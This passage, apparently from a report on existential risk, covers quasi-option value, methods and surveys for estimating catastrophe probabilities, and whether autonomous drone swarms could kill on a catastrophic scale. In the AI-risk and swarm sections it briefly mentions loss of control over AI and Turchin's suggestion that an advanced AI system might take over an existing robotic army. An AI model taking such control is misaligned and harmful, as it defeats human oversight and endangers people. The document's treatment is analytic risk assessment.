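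History also suggests that the dilemma is less disabling than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) reviews forty years of experience. Regulators cleaned up many pollutants because they already understood how those substances did harm, even when the technology was new. Engineers made aviation and nuclear power safer by adding several layers of protection before they fully understood how accidents might happen. Biologists paused gene-splicing research in the 1970s while they assessed its dangers.

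The harder cases were those in which scientists first had to discover how a technology did harm, as when chemists found in the 1970s that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators destroyed ozone. Parson also expects difficulty when the harm depends on how people and governments react, as in an arms race, and when one name covers many different technologies, as with AI.

Most of the successes depended on governments having time to catch up. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments made manufacturers clean them up. Parson warns that this pattern counts as success only if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapses or irreversible damage. An existential risk cannot meet that condition, because the damage it threatens is irreversible by definition.

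### How irreversibility changes a decision

If people can't repair a mistake, it may be better to learn more before acting. Two 1974 papers expressed this idea mathematically, one by the economist Claude Henry and the other Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Their problem was whether to develop natural land. Someone who clears a forest this year can't restore it next year if biologists find that it was valuable, but someone who keeps it can still clear it later.

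An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares clearing a forest now with keeping it permanently, and leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

In an invented example, a new technology would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. The probability that it is harmful is 0.2, in which case it causes a loss of 60 in the second period instead of the benefit. Anyone who waits until the second period will know by then, from research, whether the technology is harmful.

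| Choice | If harmless (0.8) | If harmful (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deploy now, with no way to withdraw | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 60 = −50 | 6 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Deploy now, able to withdraw at once | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 18 |

The best choice is to deploy a technology that people can withdraw, which is worth 18. Waiting is worth 8, because it avoids the harm but loses one period's benefit. Making withdrawal possible is therefore worth up to 10, the difference between 18 and 8. An analyst who compares only "now" with "never" would miss both options and choose to deploy now, because 6 is more than 0.

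The quasi-option value is 2 by the OECD's formula, which subtracts the better of the two immediate commitments (6) from the value of waiting (8). Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, instead calculate it as the value of keeping the option open with the prospect of learning, minus the value of keeping it open without that prospect. Without learning, the best course after the first period would be never to deploy, which is worth 0, so this measure gives 8 − 0 = 8. They treat it as a notional tax on immediate deployment. Subtracting 8 from the value of deploying now (6) leaves −2, so an analyst comparing "now" with "never" would correctly hold back. Waiting is the better choice under both formulas, but anyone who quotes a quasi-option value should say which one they used.

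Irreversibility doesn't always justify delay, as Arrow and Fisher stressed. If the harm has probability $p$, deploying now without any way to withdraw is worth $20 - 70p$, and waiting is worth $10 - 10p$. Waiting is better only if $p$ is above 1 in 6, or about 17%. Below that, it is right to deploy despite the irreversibility. An analyst who forgets that people can learn would deploy whenever $20 - 70p$ is positive, which is up to about 29%, and so would wrongly deploy when $p$ is between about 17% and 29%.

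The argument also requires that people can learn about the harm without deploying the technology. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and illustrate it with laboratory research on the medicinal value of plants in a threatened forest. Sometimes people can only learn through development, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. If nobody could discover the harm without deploying the technology, waiting would have no value in the example and deploying at once would be better.

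A trial may be better than either. Suppose that deploying at a tenth of full scale, with a tenth of the benefits and losses, would reveal the harm. The trial is worth 1 in the first period. In the second, there is an 80% chance of full deployment, worth 10, and a 20% chance of a loss of 6. The expected value is $1 + 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 6 = 7.8$, almost as good as learning from research alone. Trials work for harms that appear at small scale, such as a mechanical fault, but a trial with fifty weapons would reveal little about how rival states would respond to fifty thousand.

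Economists have seldom measured quasi-option value in real decisions. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to people in other countries.

The reliability of withdrawal could matter more when the possible loss is extreme, so a recall plan that is adequate for a faulty appliance could be reckless for a technology that might bring down civilisation. In the example, deploying now is better than waiting if withdrawal has more than a 1 in 6 chance of working. If the harm is 6,000 instead of 60, that chance has to be above 99%.

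In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the reasoning about forests to disasters. He argued that governments should sometimes pay extra to keep their options open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy shares later. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) formalises the comparison by showing that a simple model of an irreversible investment has the same structure as the forest problem. The right to postpone a decision is valuable only if people will learn more in the meantime, and they can benefit from what they learn only if they have postponed.

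### Objections to precaution

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. Patients may die while regulators gather more data on a drug. A government that delays cutting emissions avoids spending money it could never recover, but the OECD points out that the extra warming may also be permanent. Decisions should count the losses from acting and from waiting. If the opportunity in the example had a 30% chance of disappearing during the delay, waiting would be worth $0.7 \times 8 = 5.6$, and deploying at once would be better. The break-even chance is 25%. Anyone who argues that there is no time to wait should be able to say what would be lost, how likely that is, and whether acting now would prevent it.

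Sunstein also objects that precaution can forbid everything. A rule that bans any step that might cause serious harm also bans doing nothing, since that might cause serious harm too. For example, a country that gave up nuclear power as a precaution could easily lose more lives if it burned coal instead. Parson cites estimates that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 Americans in 2010, while radiation from the Chernobyl accident will eventually cause about 4,000 early deaths.

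The calculation above avoids this complaint in ordinary cases, since it permits deployment whenever the risk is small enough. The complaint applies more strongly as the potential harm grows. With a harm of 6,000, the probability at which waiting becomes better falls from 1 in 6 to 1 in 600, and with a large enough harm even a far-fetched scenario would be enough to stop a technology. An assessor can limit this problem by asking for a plausible chain of causes and by examining the alternatives just as severely, but people will still disagree about what is far-fetched.

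Another complaint is that experts have announced too many last chances, and von Foerster's date for infinite population is easy to criticise. But the Hindustan Times also reports warnings that worked, including those about acid rain and the ozone layer, where scientists could point to mounting damage and governments had a way to stop it. A successful warning can look like a false one, as when models of the COVID-19 pandemic led governments to impose lockdowns that helped to prevent the predicted deaths.

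A forecaster with good judgement can still issue a string of warnings that don't come true. If someone gives ten independent warnings and correctly puts the chance of each at 10%, there is about a 35% chance that none will come true. Ten failures would be strong evidence of bad judgement if the stated chance was 90% each time. Forecasters can protect their credibility by giving a probability, naming the option they expect to close, and saying in advance what would prove them wrong.

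### Signs that options are closing

Collingridge's tests of an easily corrected decision suggest what to watch for, and Parson's account of entrenched interests adds to them.

- *Other systems come to depend on the technology.* Removing it would then mean redesigning them as well.
- *More people can make it.* A government can negotiate with one manufacturer, but not with thousands of hobbyists. When Parson wrote, basic gene-editing kits were already on sale for about $200.
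- *Its defenders gain influence.* Companies, workers and government departments whose budgets depend on it will resist controls.
- *It spreads faster than anyone can correct it.* If the number of devices doubles every six months and governments need three years to agree on a recall, they will face 64 times as many devices when it begins.
- *The old method disappears.* Once the factories have closed and the staff have retired, going back costs much more.

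None of these gives a date for the point of no return, but an assessor can track each from year to year. If several worsened together, that would be a reason to act before anyone has proved harm.

People who profit from delay are likely to put the point of no return too late. Parson cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch is safe and political pressure favours the most optimistic estimate. A good safety record can mislead in the same way. Biologists resumed gene-splicing under stricter rules and no disaster followed, but Parson admits that they may have been lucky rather than right.

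Placing the point too early causes different harms. People who think they have already lost may stop trying, as if the canoeist put down her paddle with 100 metres to go. If preventing a permanent dictatorship would save 95 of the invented units, an effort that uses 1 unit is worth making even with a 2% chance of success. Others may rush into something they can't undo, such as giving one government permanent emergency powers.

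Parson suggests introducing controls early but designing them so that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect them as they learn. He concedes that this would move some power from elected bodies to experts. This approach suits an assessor who can only say that the point of no return is between five and twenty years away. Light, adjustable controls should be in place before the fifth year, and researchers can meanwhile try to find out whether burdensome, permanent ones are necessary.

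## Estimating how likely the outcome is

How far a government should restrict a technology depends partly on how likely the technology is to cause a catastrophe. Researchers have no past cases to count, so they estimate that likelihood with methods borrowed from engineering, epidemiology and intelligence work.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, collected 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They also informally rated ten methods of producing such estimates on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for a small research group, and value to policymakers. Every method scored low on at least one of these criteria, and the most rigorous were among the hardest to use.

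### What each method needs and how it fails

The last column of the table gives their ratings for rigour.

| Method | What it needs | How it fails | Rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | A record of similar, usually smaller events | Conditions change, and analysts extend the same record in different ways | Low |
| Large existing models | A tested model, of the climate for example, and people who know it well | An extreme result may be an error in the model | High |
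| Fault trees | Detailed knowledge of how a system can fail | They cope badly with failures that affect one another | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | The same knowledge, plus a probability for every link | With little evidence, the starting guesses decide the result | Medium to high |
| Individual judgement | One informed person | Overconfidence and other biases | Low to medium |
| Opinion surveys | Many experts who judge independently | Averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares | Medium |
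| Structured elicitation | Experts, a facilitator and several rounds | The choice of experts can settle the answer | Medium to high |
| Forecasts weighted by track record | People whose past forecasts someone has scored | The scores come from short-range questions | Low to medium |
| Prediction markets | Traders who expect to be paid | Nobody can collect a bet on extinction | Medium |

Extrapolation works best when new observations can correct the estimate. Based on the crater record, the chance of a large asteroid impact was 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have since identified the paths of 95% of asteroids at least a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the estimate for the coming century is now 1 in 120,000.

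Analysts sometimes estimate the probability of an unprecedented event by splitting it into steps that have precedents. To estimate the risk of a pandemic from experiments on dangerous influenza viruses, two groups of researchers combined the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that it would escape. The groups used the same model, but according to Beard and colleagues, their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

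In a fault tree, the analyst writes the disaster at the top and works backwards through everything that could cause it. If several failures must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, and if any one would be enough, combines them as alternatives. A Bayesian network also records how each event changes the probability of others, so it can represent a power cut that disables both an alarm and pumps. When Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk.

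Of the sources reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on someone's opinion, including every source on AI. Most people can learn in a few hours to state their uncertainty reliably, so that things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Few of the people who published estimates reported having had this training. Estimates also depend on how the question is framed. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers described by ÓhÉigeartaigh, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% across different framings.

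Structured elicitation can improve experts' reasoning as well as their estimates. David Manheim, a risk researcher, asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they denied it could ever happen. He then asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and got them to think through what properties the disease would need. Most of them reached a reasonable degree of agreement. One still considered it impossible but could now give a reason, namely that public health services would always respond well enough. That gives an assessor a specific claim to examine.

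Another approach is to trust people with a good forecasting record. The Good Judgement Project scored more than 2,000 volunteers on their predictions of world events and found that the best, whom it called *superforecasters*, could outperform intelligence professionals. Their advantage shrank considerably for events more than a year away, which is a serious limitation for questions about the year 2100.

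### Why survival so far is weak evidence

Humanity's past survival is a poor guide to its risk of extinction, because anyone around to check would find that their ancestors had survived, whether the risk had been 1% or 50% every thousand years. Researchers call this gap in the record the *anthropic shadow*. A survey of drivers would have a similar gap, since however dangerous the roads were, it could not include drivers who had died in crashes.

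Survivorship bias doesn't hide all the evidence. Survivors would know about a collapse that killed half of humanity, and biologists can compare our survival record with those of other mammals. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" derives a bound of 1 in 870,000 a year from the survival of the genus *Homo*, and argues that survivorship bias is unlikely to affect it much, partly because mammals in general die out at compatible rates. But the bound covers only natural hazards. Early humans also didn't depend on systems such as power grids, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a warning from the risk analyst Seth Baum that the bound ignores how natural hazards might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation.

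The record for technologies is also very short. If the risk of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of a war within a century would be 63%. There would still be a 44% chance of getting through the 81 years since 1945 without one, so the absence of a nuclear war in that time doesn't rule out a 1% annual risk. Ten years without a catastrophe from a new weapon would be even weaker evidence against a 1% annual risk, since there would be a 90% chance of ten such years at that level of risk.

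Near misses add some evidence about how likely nuclear war is. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* cites a count of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. To estimate the probability of war from the close calls, an analyst has to judge how near each one came to war. If each had a 3% chance of ending in war, the chance of at least one war was 47%, compared with 2% if each had a 0.1% chance.

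Some philosophers have tried to estimate the risk without such evidence. The *doomsday argument* assumes that we are unlikely to be among the first few per cent of all the humans who will ever live, and concludes that the human future is probably not enormously longer than the past. One version gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century, while another gives less than 2.5% over the next 5,100 years. Beard and colleagues rate these arguments very low on everything except ease of use, though they think they can help form a starting guess.

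### The gap between forecasters and experts

In 2022 Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular risks. Participants made forecasts alone, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams where they tried to persuade one another. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the answers, they rewarded participants on long-range questions for predicting the others' answers.

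In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts estimated the risk of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The median superforecaster gave a catastrophe from any cause a 9% chance by 2100, and the median expert gave it 20%. For extinction, the medians were 1% and 6%. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, which superforecasters put at 0.38% and AI experts at 3%, and it barely narrowed over months of debate.

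Part of the gap probably arises because people who already fear a technology are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar events have happened, and human extinction has never happened. Neither tendency shows which estimate is right.

A smaller follow-up suggested that timing was also important. It paired 11 people worried about AI with 11 sceptics, who spent weeks on the question. By the end, the median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20% in the worried group and about 0.1% among the sceptics. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. Many of the sceptics apparently thought that AI was dangerous but that the danger was further off.

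The tournament's shorter-range questions have since provided a partial test. The median expert expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035, but it happened in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests, superforecasters by more, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. If the sceptics gave low estimates because they expected slow progress, they should raise those estimates. But someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill everyone, so these results don't establish that 3% is the better figure.

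The gap between experts and superforecasters can reverse for smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. Superforecasters seem to think a serious AI accident is likely but doubt that it would lead to the end of humanity.

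### What 18 risks above 10% means

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures from a Delphi study, a structured method of collecting expert judgements anonymously. The team, which included researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recruited 272 AI experts in 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed every round.

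Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks, then assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

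| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated 10% or greater chance of causing a catastrophe. That number dropped to five with new measures, though all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance even then.

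These numbers are less alarming given how low the threshold for a catastrophe is. It could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the tournament's threshold, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting exercises, which required 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. The same top level also included "authoritarian lock-in", which they concede might belong in a category with 100 million deaths. It could therefore cover harms as different as a year of heavy losses from computer fraud and a permanent dictatorship.

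The study reports the mean answer, whereas the tournament's headline figures are medians, and the two can differ widely. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. The 95% interval around the mean for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, shows how much the mean might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not how far those experts might be from the truth.

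A reader also cannot add up the 18 risks to find the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, that figure would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

The study's relevant category is too broad to give an estimate for autonomous weapons, because it combines them with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and covers both states and individuals. The study is better evidence that a large group of AI specialists considers serious harm plausible within five years and thinks ordinary precautions would cut the danger by nearly half in some of the worst areas. Even this evidence deserves somewhat less weight, because people who answer surveys about AI risk may worry more than their colleagues.

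### Counting lost years instead of deaths

The 35-member Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health estimated how many years of healthy life people would lose by 2100 through illness, disability and early death. It presented its findings in Berlin in October 2026. According to NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act*, the commission examined hundreds of threats and kept 17 that could do catastrophic harm and that policy, money or innovation could reduce. Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future* gives the threshold for a major threat as a billion healthy years lost.

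The list includes smoking, air pollution and nuclear war, but the commission found that only nuclear war and the malicious use of AI had the potential to cause extinction. A *Lancet* editorial, quoted by Common Dreams, describes the likelihood of both as low. In an earlier review, ÓhÉigeartaigh judged it unlikely that a nuclear war would cause extinction directly, so experts disagree even about nuclear war, which is the better studied of the two risks.

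The commission put the potential loss from malicious AI at about 10.4 billion healthy years, roughly the same as for obesity or natural pandemics. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* explains that the comparison is uneven because the obesity figure draws on data from every country, while the AI figure is theoretical. No malicious AI event has happened on a global scale, and the forecasters who worked with the commission gave widely different estimates.

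Very different dangers can also have the same expected loss. If humanity went extinct in 2050, the roughly 10 billion people alive then would lose about 500 billion years of life by 2100. A 2% chance of that is an expected loss of about 10 billion years, and so is a 50% chance of a disaster that takes 20 billion years of life. A health ministry might treat the two risks alike, but someone assessing existential risk has to distinguish them because humanity would recover from the second.

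The commission's AI scenarios include engineered pathogens, ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks, AI-controlled nuclear weapons and a loss of control over AI itself. Its total is therefore of little use for estimating the risk from drones with conventional explosives.

### The arithmetic of a chain

An assessor who finds no usable figure for a technology has to build one, usually from a chain of necessary steps. Suppose that a laboratory virus causes an existential catastrophe only if it escapes, spreads around the world, makes most workers stay at home, stops food and power supplies, and leaves survivors who never rebuild. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole chain is

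$$0.5^5 \approx 3.1\%$$

Suppose an outcome requires five steps. If each has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the outcome is $0.5^5$, or about 3.1%. If each has a 20% chance, it is $0.2^5$, or about 0.03%. Few people could defend 20% against 50% for any of these steps, yet the choice changes the answer almost a hundredfold. The range from 0.03% to 3.1% probably overstates the uncertainty if the five judgements are independent, because either end requires all of them to be wrong in the same direction. It may not overstate it if one person made all five, because the same pessimism could bias every judgement.

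The phrase "once the earlier ones have happened" is essential. Suppose instead that an analyst gives each step a 50% chance separately, without considering the others, and that all five depend on how competent governments are. There is an even chance that governments are incompetent, in which case each step has an 80% chance, and an even chance that they are competent, in which case each has a 20% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of the chain is

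$$0.5 \times 0.8^5 + 0.5 \times 0.2^5 \approx 16.4\%$$

which is more than five times the original answer.

Dependence between the steps can also lower the risk. If the first two steps alarmed governments enough to cut the chance of each of the last three from 50% to 20%, the chance of all five steps happening would be $0.5^2 \times 0.2^3$, or 0.2%.

An outcome is more likely when several routes lead to it. If three independent routes each have a 3.1% chance of being completed, the chance that at least one is completed is 9.1%. If all three depend on the same governments in the way just described, each has a 16.4% chance, and the chance that at least one is completed is about 35%. Treating these three routes as independent would give 42%, which is too high because the conditions that complete one route tend to complete the others too.

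How finely an analyst divides the problem can change the estimate. Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, each 80% likely, gives only 11%. Listing more routes to the outcome raises the estimate. A useful check is to estimate the probability of the whole outcome directly and look for the reason if the two results differ greatly.

Combining a group's answers step by step causes another error. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that someone builds a weapon, and then the chance that it causes a catastrophe if built. Their answers are 90% and 1%, 50% and 50%, and 1% and 90%. The median for each step is 50%, and multiplying the medians gives 25%. But multiplying each expert's two answers first gives 0.9%, 25% and 0.9%, so the group's median for the chance of a catastrophe is 0.9%.

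### What an estimate has to state

An estimate of risk has to state the definition chosen in the first step, including a threshold of severity, as Baum (2020) argues in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*. Without that definition, nobody could tell what would make a claim such as "a 10% risk from AI" wrong.

An estimate needs to state the period it covers, because a 10% risk every five years, if it stayed the same, would become 79% over 75 years. It should also state how the outcome would come about, because two people can agree on the total risk while one fears pathogens and the other fears a coup, and they would spend money on different defences. Finally, it should name the policies it assumes, since the Delphi panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12% when the assumed policies changed.

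A range conveys uncertainty more honestly than a single figure, provided that the estimator explains where it comes from. Beard and colleagues recommend reporting how likely an outcome is separately from how confident the estimators are, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. For example, someone might assign a 50% chance both to a coin landing heads and to the success of a treaty they know nothing about, but new information should change the treaty estimate much more easily.

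Finally, the estimator should say what would change the estimate. A complete estimate, with invented figures, might read: "Under present policies, there is a 0.1% to 2% chance that by 2050 a virus from a laboratory will spread worldwide before anyone detects it and kill at least a tenth of humanity. My confidence is low. I would halve both figures if most countries inspected their laboratories independently, and double them if another laboratory leak caused an epidemic."

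## Could autonomous weapons kill on a catastrophic scale?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. How many people such weapons could kill depends on how many someone could build and deliver, and on how often each would succeed. It also depends on what counts as autonomous. Drones already kill a great many people in war, but human operators still choose most of the targets.

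### What makes a weapon autonomous

The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) define autonomous weapons in almost the same way. The department's 2012 definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), covers a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", where "engage" means to use force against. The department reissued its policy as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition, but Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports that states settled on basic elements of one in September 2026.

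The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that once an autonomous weapon is activated, its sensors detect something such as heat, movement or weight, and it strikes when the signal matches a general profile of a target. The person who activated it therefore can't choose, or even know, exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The weapon doesn't need to contain any AI, so a landmine qualifies as an autonomous weapon.

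| Arrangement | What a person decides | Example | Autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Where the weapon goes and what it hits | A drone with a pilot on the ground | No |
| Lock-on | What it hits, after which software steers | Many attack drones in Ukraine | No |
| Supervised autonomy | When to switch it on, and whether to cancel an attack | Anti-missile guns on warships | Yes |
| Full autonomy | When and where to release it, and against what kind of target | Landmines | Yes |

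Software that recommends targets to an officer is outside the definition, because the officer still makes the choice.

An outsider can't always tell which row a weapon belongs in. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) points out that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy and that only doctrine and policy keep a person involved. Governments can change a policy much faster than they can build a new arsenal. The American policy is under revision. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, described in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

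### What armed forces were using in 2025 and 2026

Most autonomous weapons in service attack incoming missiles, radars or warships. According to the ICRC, armed forces mostly use them where there are no civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them and can step in. Mines are the main exception. A 2017 survey found 49 deployed systems that could attack targets without an operator, and the number has since grown substantially, according to *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023), a chapter by CSER researchers in *The Era of Global Risk*.

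The war in Ukraine has produced the most closely examined case of a drone choosing its own target. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials and drone specialists concluded that operators had sent the drone to the station and that software had picked the final target there, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The drones in the attack carried cameras but had no antennas for an operator's signals. Specialists who read the onboard computer's code said it showed what kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

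Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* explains that the missing antennas prove little by themselves, because a drone can follow a programmed route without any contact. The code is better evidence, but the specialists who described it belong to one side in the war, and Russia has not publicly confirmed their account. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, told reporters that if the findings are correct, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing civilians. The drone seems to have missed its target, since it hit the wall of a neighbouring building.

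About six drones flew together in the attack, but none was transmitting radio signals, and the investigators described no other means of dividing up targets. The attack therefore doesn't show that Russia has a working *swarm*, meaning many autonomous weapons that coordinate with one another.

Ukraine is testing similar systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, and nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Elsewhere, both armies use machine vision on a large scale only for locking on to targets that an operator has already chosen, Meduza reports. A person also chooses the target and orders the attack when Ukraine uses its newest interceptor drones.

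Evidence of autonomy is much thinner in other wars. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, counts the drones in Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and Sudan as autonomous weapons but gives no evidence that any of them chose a target. Drones have clearly killed people in these wars. In Sudan, drone attacks on a single weekend in November 2026 reportedly killed at least 19 people, including 10 children. Israel says its software helps analysts sift intelligence and that officers approve each target, which would make the software a decision aid. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish-made drone had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya without an operator.

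### The argument that swarms are weapons of mass destruction

An army that wants to kill ten times as many people with rifles, tanks or piloted drones needs roughly ten times as many soldiers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that autonomous weapons would break this link, because a handful of people could launch a million of them. He helped the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, make a short fictional film about this idea, *Slaughterbots* (2017). In the film, tiny drones recognise and kill particular people, and an unidentified group later uses the drones against students at a university. Turchin says in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* that the film attracted several million views and started a public debate.

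Paul Scharre, who had helped write the 2012 American policy, published a reply, *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"*. He doubted that governments would mass-produce such weapons to kill civilians, and he thought something as simple as netting could protect people from very small drones. Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and two colleagues answered that states might well have reasons to build large drone forces, that defence was harder than Scharre supposed and that terrorists could get the weapons.

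Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute and one of those two colleagues, later made the argument more precise in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person directly kill many people with very little support. Anti-personnel swarms would meet this definition, but tanks would not.

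Aguirre supposes that mass production cuts the price of a small armed drone to $100, that half of the drones succeed, and that delivery doubles the cost. Each death would then cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. He compares this with a nuclear strike on a large city, which might kill 200,000 people but requires a warhead costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and a development programme costing billions. Swarms would also be harder to detect than nuclear weapons and would probably get cheaper and more effective as technology improved.

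He also thinks leaders would be more willing to use them. A swarm would leave buildings standing and the land habitable, so an invader could occupy what it had attacked. It could spare children or target an ethnic group. The ability to discriminate might make killers more careful, but it might also help them justify a massacre to themselves.

The argument about numbers of people correctly shows that the size of an army would no longer limit the size of a massacre, but the number of weapons still would. Aguirre's example of 100,000 deaths is a hundredth of the 10 million deaths given in the second section as the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe. A weapon can therefore meet his definition of mass destruction without being able to threaten civilisation.

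### Turchin's four conditions

Turchin turned the usual objections to the film into conditions. In his view, drone swarms become a global catastrophic risk only if artificial general intelligence comes late, drones become extremely cheap, defences lag behind, and armed forces adopt swarms as a strategic weapon that can kill civilians.

Turchin includes the delay to general AI because a superintelligent system, if it came first, would be a greater danger than any swarm. This condition looks less likely to hold than when he wrote, since AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. But it is the least convincing of the four conditions, because he also suggests that an advanced AI system might take over an existing robotic army. In that case, the early arrival of general AI would make a stockpile of drones more dangerous.

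He writes in the abstract that the drones would have to cost less than $1 each, but in the body of the paper he gives the limit as less than $10 and perhaps less than $1. He assumes that a superpower would spend at most about $100 billion on such a weapon and that the world has roughly 10 billion people. That budget would allow $10 per drone if every drone killed one person, or $1 if only one in ten succeeded.

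He expects defences to lag because they are expensive and appear only after the weapons they counter. Lasers and guns protect only a small area, and people can't live in basements for more than a few days. He concludes that a few thousand people would have good protection and billions would have none. This probably exaggerates the attacker's advantage, since it assumes that almost every drone sent against an unprotected person would kill. Bad weather, mechanical faults and closed doors would stop many of them.

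The last condition concerns intentions. Turchin can imagine an arms race in which rivals build far more drones than they need, as the nuclear powers did with warheads, followed by a world war, a cyberattack or a mistaken command that turns the drones on everyone.

He puts the chance that drone swarms cause human extinction at about 1%, but gives no time period or calculation, so the figure means little more than "possible but unlikely". He thinks swarms are much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe with several causes, such as a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons. He thinks humanity could survive even if swarms killed nine people in ten.

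### Barriers and disincentives

Maas and colleagues use a lower threshold than Turchin's. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people in several regions of the world within a few years. They still conclude that swarms are unlikely to reach this threshold in the near future.

They first consider terrorists, who might buy drones or seize control of somebody else's. A terrorist group might kill many people in one place, but it would struggle to prepare attacks around the world without anyone noticing. States have more resources, but they also have other means of killing on a vast scale. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million, not counting the aircraft that carries it, and a North Korean warhead costs an estimated $18 million to $53 million. By comparison, $40 million for 100,000 deaths is not cheap. Maas and colleagues think that swarms are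 probably less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not by a wide margin. Swarms might still appeal to a government that can't obtain uranium or plutonium.

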